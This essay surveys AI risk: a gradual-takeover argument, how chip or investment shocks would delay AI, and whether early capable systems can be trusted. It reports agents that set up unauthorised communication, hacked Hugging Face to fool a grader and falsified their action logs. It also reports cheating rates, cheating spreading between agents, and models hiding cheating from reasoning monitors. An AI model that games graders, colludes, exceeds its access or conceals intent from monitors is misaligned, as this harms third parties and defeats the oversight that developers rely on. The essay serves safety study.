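Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong, argues in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* that most biological humans would probably die out within 10 to 80 years even if the hopeful sceptics are right about the next few years. He assumes that AI develops smoothly, defences hold and the first very powerful systems are fairly kind. He considers these assumptions very unrealistic, but grants them because many people seem to believe something like them.

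Arnold assumes that nobody has fully solved alignment and that no single authority is in charge. In this scenario, digital minds can easily copy and alter themselves, and at least one group of them wants to expand as fast as possible. The others can tolerate this while the solar system has unclaimed resources. Once all the resources are claimed, the groups that expanded fastest own most of them, and their descendants have inherited the desire to expand.

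The process can be quick. A group that began with a millionth of everyone else's resources, and doubled its holdings relative to theirs each year, would catch up in about 20 years, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The other AI systems could remain as kind as ever and still lose control. This could happen without any single moment of takeover, so a forecaster who counted only sudden takeovers would record this future as a success.

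Arnold illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded player has to build factories to get home. He tried not to harm the planet's native creatures, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found oil elsewhere, though it took considerable time, and was struck by how much easier it would have been to destroy the colony. A game is weak evidence, but he also points to the European division of Africa and the American seizure of native land. The people who did these things had ordinary human values, so roughly human-level alignment may not protect a much weaker group.

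Arnold thinks superintelligent systems could probably prevent this outcome by agreeing on permanent safeguards. They would have to do so while the systems that cared about people were still dominant. If they think thousands of times faster than humans, a one-year delay could allow the equivalent of thousands of years of cultural change. The safeguards would need to be strong enough to stop any runaway group, yet flexible enough to let valuable new ways of living develop. The economist Robin Hanson, from whom Arnold takes much of the argument, objects that such safeguards would require an absurd amount of power and could cause stagnation. Arnold agrees and says this is why the problem is hard.

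He is not very confident in his conclusion, and says only that he has yet to see a convincing counterargument. One reader compared the task to watching the first steam engines in 1712 and trying to make sure that industrialisation went well. Nobody could have foreseen most of the consequences, and the reader thought an ambitious plan might have made matters worse. But people in the steam age could correct many of their mistakes later, through factory laws and public health measures. In the future Arnold describes, the people who wanted to make such corrections might no longer have the power to do so.

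## How long an economic or supply shock would delay AI

If chip factories stopped for four years, AI would probably lose less than four years of progress, because researchers could keep finding better ways to use the chips they already had. How much less would depend mainly on whether that research itself needs a growing supply of compute.

### What drives AI progress

Developers make AI more capable by training it with more compute and by improving the software (the algorithms and the training data). Research labour, which increasingly comes from AI systems, contributes indirectly by improving the software. Forecasters often multiply compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute". If better software halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, each chip counts as two.

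According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs and better chips, whose performance per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly than training compute, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

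Software progress is harder to measure, because companies often keep their training compute secret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that roughly agree, with the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months, or a three- to fourfold gain a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

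Some of these gains may exist only because developers keep scaling up. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach the same result in a small training run. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. A company whose training runs stopped growing would miss out on such improvements, but it could still gain from better training data, which probably explains much of the measured progress.

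### A worked example

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after a further thousandfold increase in effective compute. The figure is arbitrary, but the method works for any other. If compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and software efficiency by a factor of *s*, the increase takes

ln 1000 ÷ ln(*c* × *s*) years.

If compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, a thousandfold combined gain takes ln 1000 ÷ ln 15, or about 2.6 years. If investors stopped increasing their spending, compute might grow only 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves. With software still improving threefold, the same gain would take ln 1000 ÷ ln 4.5, or about 4.6 years, so the shock would delay it by about two years.

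The delay is much longer if software progress also slows. In the table, "halves" means software efficiency doubles half as often as before. In the last row, software progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth, to about a quarter of its former rate.

| | Software had been improving 3× a year | Software had been improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Compute slows, software unaffected | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
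| Compute slows, software progress halves | 7.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Compute and software slow in proportion | 10.1 years | 7.0 years |

The same shock can therefore delay AI by less than a year or by more than seven. The table also assumes that compute would otherwise have kept growing fivefold a year, which is doubtful. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth will slow after 2028 even without a shock. If compute would have grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and software by a factor of three, the thousandfold gain would have taken 3.4 years anyway, and the shock would delay it by little more than a year.

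### A published model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues for the last row of the table. It studies time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

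Their model assumes that software improves through experiments, and that experiments need compute. If *A* is software efficiency and *E* is the compute spent on experiments, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

A positive β means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, so steady progress requires steadily growing compute for experiments. In the long run, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as this compute. One estimate puts the ratio at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Because time horizons and research compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

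Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. The model projects that, on those plans, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

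The model implies that within a family of AI models that share the same algorithms, each doubling of training compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same factor. This was roughly true in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. If the levelling off is real, delays would be longer, and AI that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive.

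The model's weakest part is its assumption about labour. Adding human researchers hardly changes its result, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. But the model rules out a future in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that a shortage of chips no longer holds them back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sees a good chance of this. Epoch AI's essay expects compute to be a strong constraint, but still gives roughly a 15 percent chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year, in which case a chip shortage would barely matter.

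### How far software depends on compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Researchers could have produced half of them with eight H100 chips. A shock would leave the leading companies with hundreds of thousands of chips, so this finding counts against the last row of the table. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly argues that researchers could keep improving models if the world's compute suddenly stopped growing, and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 worked under hardware constraints.

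But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations in Barnett's catalogue doubles each year. Researchers can invent a method on a few chips, but finding out whether it is worth using is harder, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes a middle position, predicting that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that extra investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. For a shock of a few years, the middle rows of the table seem more plausible than the last one.

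An AI company could largely settle the question by giving comparable research teams very different amounts of compute and then testing their ideas at full scale. Epoch AI's essay calls for this kind of evidence, and for larger versions of the transformer experiment. Chinese developers, who have fewer chips, provide a rough natural experiment, but researchers would first have to separate what those developers discovered themselves from what they learned by copying American models. An actual slowdown in research compute would be the best test. Epoch's essay notes that models recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, but this doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, whose model concerns all research compute, including experiments.

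### An investment bust

AI companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, and expensive short-term compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the $895 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

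Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, so these funds alone would cover more than three years at the current rate. But the commitments only make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly.

The companies that own most of the data centres are also financially stretched. In June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of American GDP. A sudden stop in this spending would therefore hurt the wider economy.

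Lenders have so far been willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of that debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest. The essay concludes that finance is unlikely to limit growth in the near term. That was reasonable in August 2026, but it reflects lenders' confidence, which disappears in a bust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if the money already spent fails to produce revenue.

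In a bust, companies would cancel data centres they had not started and stop ordering chips, but they would probably keep using the data centres and chips they already had. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, so if its owner went bankrupt, a buyer would have good reason to keep it running.

Compute would also keep growing for a while. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If they had spent the same amount again on chips with 49 percent more performance per dollar, they would have added about 20 million more and doubled the stock. Even if they had cut spending by three quarters, the stock would have grown by a quarter. Once investors returned, companies could buy chips within about half a year, but building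 a very large new data centre would take around two years.

### The loss of Taiwan's chip production

A war over Taiwan would immediately cut off most new chips, no matter how much money investors had. Existing chips would keep working, and few would wear out quickly, because two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

The leading AI companies could even keep expanding for a time without new chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow about fivefold if they could outbid everyone else for the rest. Anthropic has already rented an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. However, the share left for them to acquire is shrinking. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's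 stock triples, they will be using about 80 percent of it within five years. A war at that point would slow them much sooner than a war now.

Recovery would depend on what survived elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that manufacturers need about two years to upgrade an existing factory substantially, partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new cutting-edge factory takes four or five years. These figures are for peacetime. A wartime government could speed up permits, but it would also compete with other countries for the same machines and engineers.

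If compute stopped growing for four years while software kept improving threefold a year, software would become 81 times as efficient. Compute and software together normally improve fifteenfold a year, so developers would otherwise have made an 81-fold gain in 1.6 years, and the halt would delay them by 2.4 years. If software improved tenfold a year, the normal combined rate would be fiftyfold, and the delay would be about 1.6 years.

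*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, designed for the takeoff period. The model assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and that compute normally doubles every six months. By its equations, four years of research with a fixed stock of chips would achieve what would otherwise have taken about 1.9 years, a delay of about 2.1 years. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software progress would also gradually fade, and the halt would delay AI by most of the four years.

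### Shortages of power, memory and packaging

AI companies already face less dramatic shortages. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state. Large power plants have historically taken two to six years to build in the United States. Memory accounted for 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components in May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024. The step that joins memory and processor into a working chip, called packaging, depends heavily on TSMC, so a war over Taiwan would interrupt packaging too.

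Such shortages raise prices and slow growth but rarely stop it. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Suppose shortages cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. The thousandfold gain in the earlier example would then take about 11 months longer if software progress were unaffected, and almost two years longer if it slowed in proportion.

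Companies also learn to use computing power more efficiently. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. Greater efficiency makes agents cheaper to run but does not necessarily make larger training runs possible.

Over a longer period, ordinary construction delays could slow AI more than any single shortage. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On that estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. This effect was not yet obvious in late 2026, when OpenAI's spending on compute was still tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

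Recent shocks have had little visible effect on these figures. Growth in quarterly chip capacity fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, but that drop came before the tariffs of 2025 and the Iran war of 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The build-out might have been faster without the tariffs and the war, but any slowdown they caused was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. An outside shock would therefore have to be far larger to delay AI by several years.

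### Whether a delay would make AI safer

A delay helps only if people get more safety work done before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose researchers would have three years without a shock, and a shock gives them two more. If the shock also cuts safety effort by 40 percent, they do 5 × 0.6 = 3 years' worth of work and gain nothing. In general, a delay of *D* years added to an original *T* years is worthless if safety effort falls by a fraction *D* ÷ (*T* + *D*). If the shock delays AI by only one year, a smaller cut of 25 percent cancels the benefit.

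Cuts of that size are easy to imagine, because most safety research brings in no revenue and a company that can't pay for its data centres will look first for cuts in work its customers would not miss. But much alignment research needs few large experiments, so a government or charity could fund it cheaply through a recession. Unrented chips might make it cheaper still. Some of the researchers laid off by AI companies might also move into safety work if somebody paid them.

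A bust would probably leave fewer companies controlling more of the chips. Epoch AI's account of Anthropic's financing describes how this could happen. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for their sale. At one of the data centres built for Anthropic, Google can assume the lease if the intermediary stops paying rent. Fewer competitors might mean less pressure to rush and a longer lead for whoever remained. But the survivors would be the companies with the most money, and nothing suggests these would also be the most careful.

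The effect of a shock on US rivalry with China would depend on which country suffered more. An American bust could persuade the US government to rescue its AI industry with military funding, and officials who had just funded a race would be reluctant to slow it down. A war over Taiwan would make the verified slowdown in Plan A almost impossible to negotiate until the war ended.

Progress could also rebound after a chip shortage. Algorithms would keep improving while chips were scarce, whereas Plan A holds back algorithms while chips accumulate. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years each new chip would do the work of 81 chips running the old algorithms. Developers would also be putting several years of untested ideas into their first large training runs all at once, so the alignment problems would arrive close together.

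The improvement in software would also make later limits on compute harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of software progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needed 100,000 chips before a four-year shortage would need only about 1,200 afterwards. Governments that wanted a treaty would do better to negotiate it during the shortage than after it.

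The date of the shock may matter as much as its length, because an early shock would interrupt the growth that leads to very capable systems, while a late one would leave a great deal of computing power in place. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. If those models could already do AI research, a blockade of Taiwan in 2028 would not stop them, and the companies that owned the chips would have a strong reason to use the models to find a way around the shortage.

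## Whether the first very capable systems will be safe enough to use

A delay only gives people time to work, and in most of these scenarios AI systems do much of that work. The first very capable systems therefore have to be honest enough to trust, or at least clumsy enough that people would catch them misbehaving. In 2023 Karnofsky could only guess whether they would be. Since then, companies have let AI agents work for hours or days with little supervision, and researchers have recorded a good deal about how they behave.

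Most of the evidence concerns cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score in ways that its instructions forbid or its developers never intended. Cheating on a test is far less serious than taking over the world. But an AI that faked a result while doing safety research could leave people worse off than if they hadn't used it, because they would act on the result.

### The Hugging Face incident

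In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

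The investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader. Kokotajlo described the model as looking for an answer key, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They believed that the grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

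OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four behaviours: cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also run the test without safeguards that it applies to its public products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

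According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the July attack is the worst case the company has found among its own models. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Other developers have had similar trouble. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October, agents taking part in an outside firm's alignment tests probed the group's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

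### Karnofsky's four conditions since 2023

Karnofsky's first condition was accurate feedback. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as training went on and that training had reinforced them. One agent that had to recreate a software package got hold of the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Karnofsky was right that companies would invest in better feedback for their own reasons, but more capable models have found more complicated ways to cheat, and graders have not improved enough to catch them.

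He also hoped that a model trained on human writing would naturally learn the rule its developers intended. The July agents knew what people wanted. One observed that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and many others recognised that it was outside their task. Most of those on the board at the time joined in anyway, though a few refused on ethical grounds and some tried to stop others from leaking private data. Understanding the intended rule was therefore not enough to make an agent follow it. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, so small differences in what each copy had read may have decided how it acted.

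The condition about rewarding steps instead of outcomes has fared worst. From 2024 onwards, developers trained models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a computer could check, and then extended the method to long tasks. The transcripts from July often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and some agents could work for days, so nobody could have approved each step. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This moves training partway back towards what Karnofsky wanted, provided the graders can distinguish good conduct from a convincing imitation.

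The evidence on ambitious goals is more reassuring. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators reported no sign that they sought power for its own sake. When Hugging Face shut them out, some decided to wait until the service recovered. But to get that score, they collected passwords and computing power, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In July they broke into another company in pursuit of a very modest goal, not the kind of ambitious goal Karnofsky had worried about.

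So feedback and outcome-based training have gone worse than he hoped, and the other two conditions are still in doubt. This doesn't make takeover likely by itself, but it does mean that developers can no longer count on good behaviour as a by-product of how they train models, and have to work towards it deliberately.

### How often models cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's computer-security tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that checked the runs may have missed some cases. More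 capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI infers that cheating depends a lot on how a developer trains its models.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and repeats each version five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

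| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between the top two models means little, but the top and bottom models differ nearly eightyfold. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Google's models are spread over much of the table, so knowing who built a model isn't enough to decide how far to trust it.

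Even if agents cheated at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, a research programme that ran a million tasks a day would produce 8,000 bad results a day for people to find. The real number could be much lower, because Gray Swan designs its scenarios to tempt agents, or higher, because alignment research includes many tasks that nobody knows how to grade.

### Cheating that spreads

Karnofsky's second stage and the hopeful branch of *AI 2027* both rely on very large numbers of copies working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so around other agents. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. To stay honest, an agent had to submit correct code and fail that test, or point out that the test was wrong. The instructions forbade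 writing code just to pass the faulty test.

In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those submissions still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

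Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent against 32 percent), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat; one honest warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

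Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used the same kind of task.

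The results resemble what happened in July, when agents with qualms dropped them after a message from another agent. The results also make a low cheating rate a less reliable measure of safety, because a developer that tests each model alone could approve one that cheats in most cases once it works in a team. Developers can fix this fairly easily by testing teams and carefully choosing what each agent sees of the others' work.

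### Why the faults may be fixable

The hopeful reading is that researchers can see the problem well enough to count the cheating, compare developers and trace the causes. Developers' efforts also seem to reduce it. The news site Forkast reported that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested before. A few months later, OpenAI's next generation had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's comparison. The two tests differ, so the results don't prove improvement, but they are what one would expect if the company had worked on the problem.

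Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a similar success in *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic measured agentic misalignment, in which an agent deliberately acts against the organisation it works for, and the rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple is also encouraged that current models are better aligned than he anticipated, though he still puts the existential risk from AI at 5 percent or higher.

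Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan based on this optimism. Developers train a model as well as they can, then audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until they see no more warning signs, and keep monitoring the model after release. The plan doesn't require a deep theory of alignment, but it assumes that the process will succeed after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model which passes is very likely to be aligned.

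The second assumption depends on how often training goes wrong as well as on how good the audits are. Suppose a fraction *p* of training attempts produce a misaligned model, the audits catch such a model with probability *d*, and aligned models always pass. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is then

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Six independent audits that each caught half of all misaligned models would together miss one in 64. If the audits tended to miss the same models, they might together miss one in five.

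| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Audits miss 1 in 64 | Audits miss 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 64% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |

Someone who expects training to go fairly well can therefore trust the bumpers, but even excellent audits would not justify that trust for someone who expects training to fail nearly every time. Anthropic admits that the answer depends on these prior beliefs. Finding the true cause of a warning would make later attempts less likely to go wrong. But each new attempt also selects slightly for models that the audits cannot catch, which is the flaw Max Harms saw in the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*.

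The July incident supports part of this plan. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, had it been applied to these tests. But the agents did their damage during an evaluation, when a developer is supposed to be finding out whether a model is dangerous. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what that meant. A developer can fix visible faults only if someone who sees them has the authority and time to stop the work.

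### Why the visible faults may not be the ones that matter

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic begins *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* by calling most current models "pretty well aligned". He would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away faults they could easily detect. He worries about systems smarter than their supervisors, and about training on long tasks, which could favour systems that seek power. Leike agrees that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what their models produce. Once people can't, developers who improve a model's score on a safety test will be relying on a test that nobody fully understands. Both men wrote before the July incident, which was a failure under the easier conditions Leike describes.

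One reply to Hubinger is that reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, and that it would take an enormous amount of it to turn a model built from human writing into a ruthless pursuer of goals. On this view, the success of current methods is already evidence about the hard part, since very capable models could have turned out ruthless and mostly did not. This reply was more convincing when models were trained with little reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw complicated cheating and unauthorised communication increase within a single training run, so reinforcement learning can change behaviour quite quickly, even if it has not yet produced anything like a lasting ambition.

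The worried reading can also explain the falling rates. In an experiment that Vaid describes, developers penalised models whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from training, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. A lower rate of detected cheating can therefore mean more honesty or better concealment, and the company in *AI 2027* faces the same ambiguity over invented data. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that when asked afterwards they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's confidence in its monitors may still be justified for a long attack, which is hard to carry out without planning in words, but a small shortcut doesn't need such planning.

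For now, models are not very good at recognising what a test is for. In one assessment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test was measuring and was completely wrong in about 70 percent of the samples, according to Forkast. Its attempts to manipulate the result therefore mostly failed. This is reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol, but much less so about its successors.

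Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the July agents could have hidden far more than they did. In *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that they were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to fool people. The incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside such a company, though a takeover would need many further steps. She doubts that people will get another warning this clear, because the next such group might hide the evidence of what it did.

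Her estimate is an impression, and the same events can be described more calmly. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, notes that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual guardrails, that it may have set up its test environment badly, and that AI systems had been cheating on benchmarks for years. The essay still concludes that people who deny this was a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. The calmer description is right about the causes, and a careful company could remove all of them. But the causes were ordinary, and companies will make ordinary mistakes with stronger models too, so this description is less reassuring about the future.

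In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues had to rely on an AI they could not fully trust, which is the problem that all these scenarios have to solve. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers caught a number of errors and no deliberate lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. They still thought the help was worth having, since they could not have done the work in the time available without it. Most alignment researchers will probably also choose to use help from models they cannot fully trust.

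### Findings that would change a fair-minded reader's mind

Both camps already expect low scores on published tests and incidents in which agents plan their misbehaviour in plain English, so another example of either should not change anyone's views much.

Tests that developers had not seen would be more informative, especially if the agents worked in teams and could see one another's graded work, as Vaid recommends. If the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models kept their cheating rates near zero in such tests, this would be good evidence that training had changed their general behaviour. If the rates jumped, developers had probably trained away only the cheating they were measuring. If cheating rose steadily with capability despite growing investment in safety training, that would also support the more worried view, but AISI has not found such a trend.

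Anthropic proposes a harder test of the audits. One team, with full knowledge of the audits, trains a deliberately misaligned model to pass them, and the auditors have to catch it. If the auditors won repeatedly against different teams, without knowing which models were planted, the bumpers would look much more dependable. The evidence would still be indirect, because accidental misalignment may look different from anything a team would think to build. If the model passed, the plan would lose its central premise, and developers would need to know that before relying on the audits for anything important.

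Researchers could also look for signs inside a model that it recognises a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. The model would deserve more trust if it behaved equally well either way, but worse behaviour would mean it had been behaving well because it recognised the test.

The most alarming discovery would be a serious fault, found only by chance, in a released model that had passed several independent audits. Anthropic wrote in its essay on bumpers that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring faults that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is mildly reassuring, but people who rely on tests will rarely find the faults those tests miss.

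People can get useful work from the first very capable systems wherever they can check the results. But AISI lists safety research among the fields where checking is hardest.

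## Whether AI systems can do the alignment research

AI companies were already planning to delegate alignment research to AI systems when no system could yet do it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, and set a goal of working out how to align superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on an enormous scale. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share.

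The idea of automating alignment research survived, and Karnofsky's second stage, the hopeful branch of *AI 2027* and Plan A all depend on it. Leike went to Anthropic, which has since published some of the most informative experiments on the subject.

### The argument in steps

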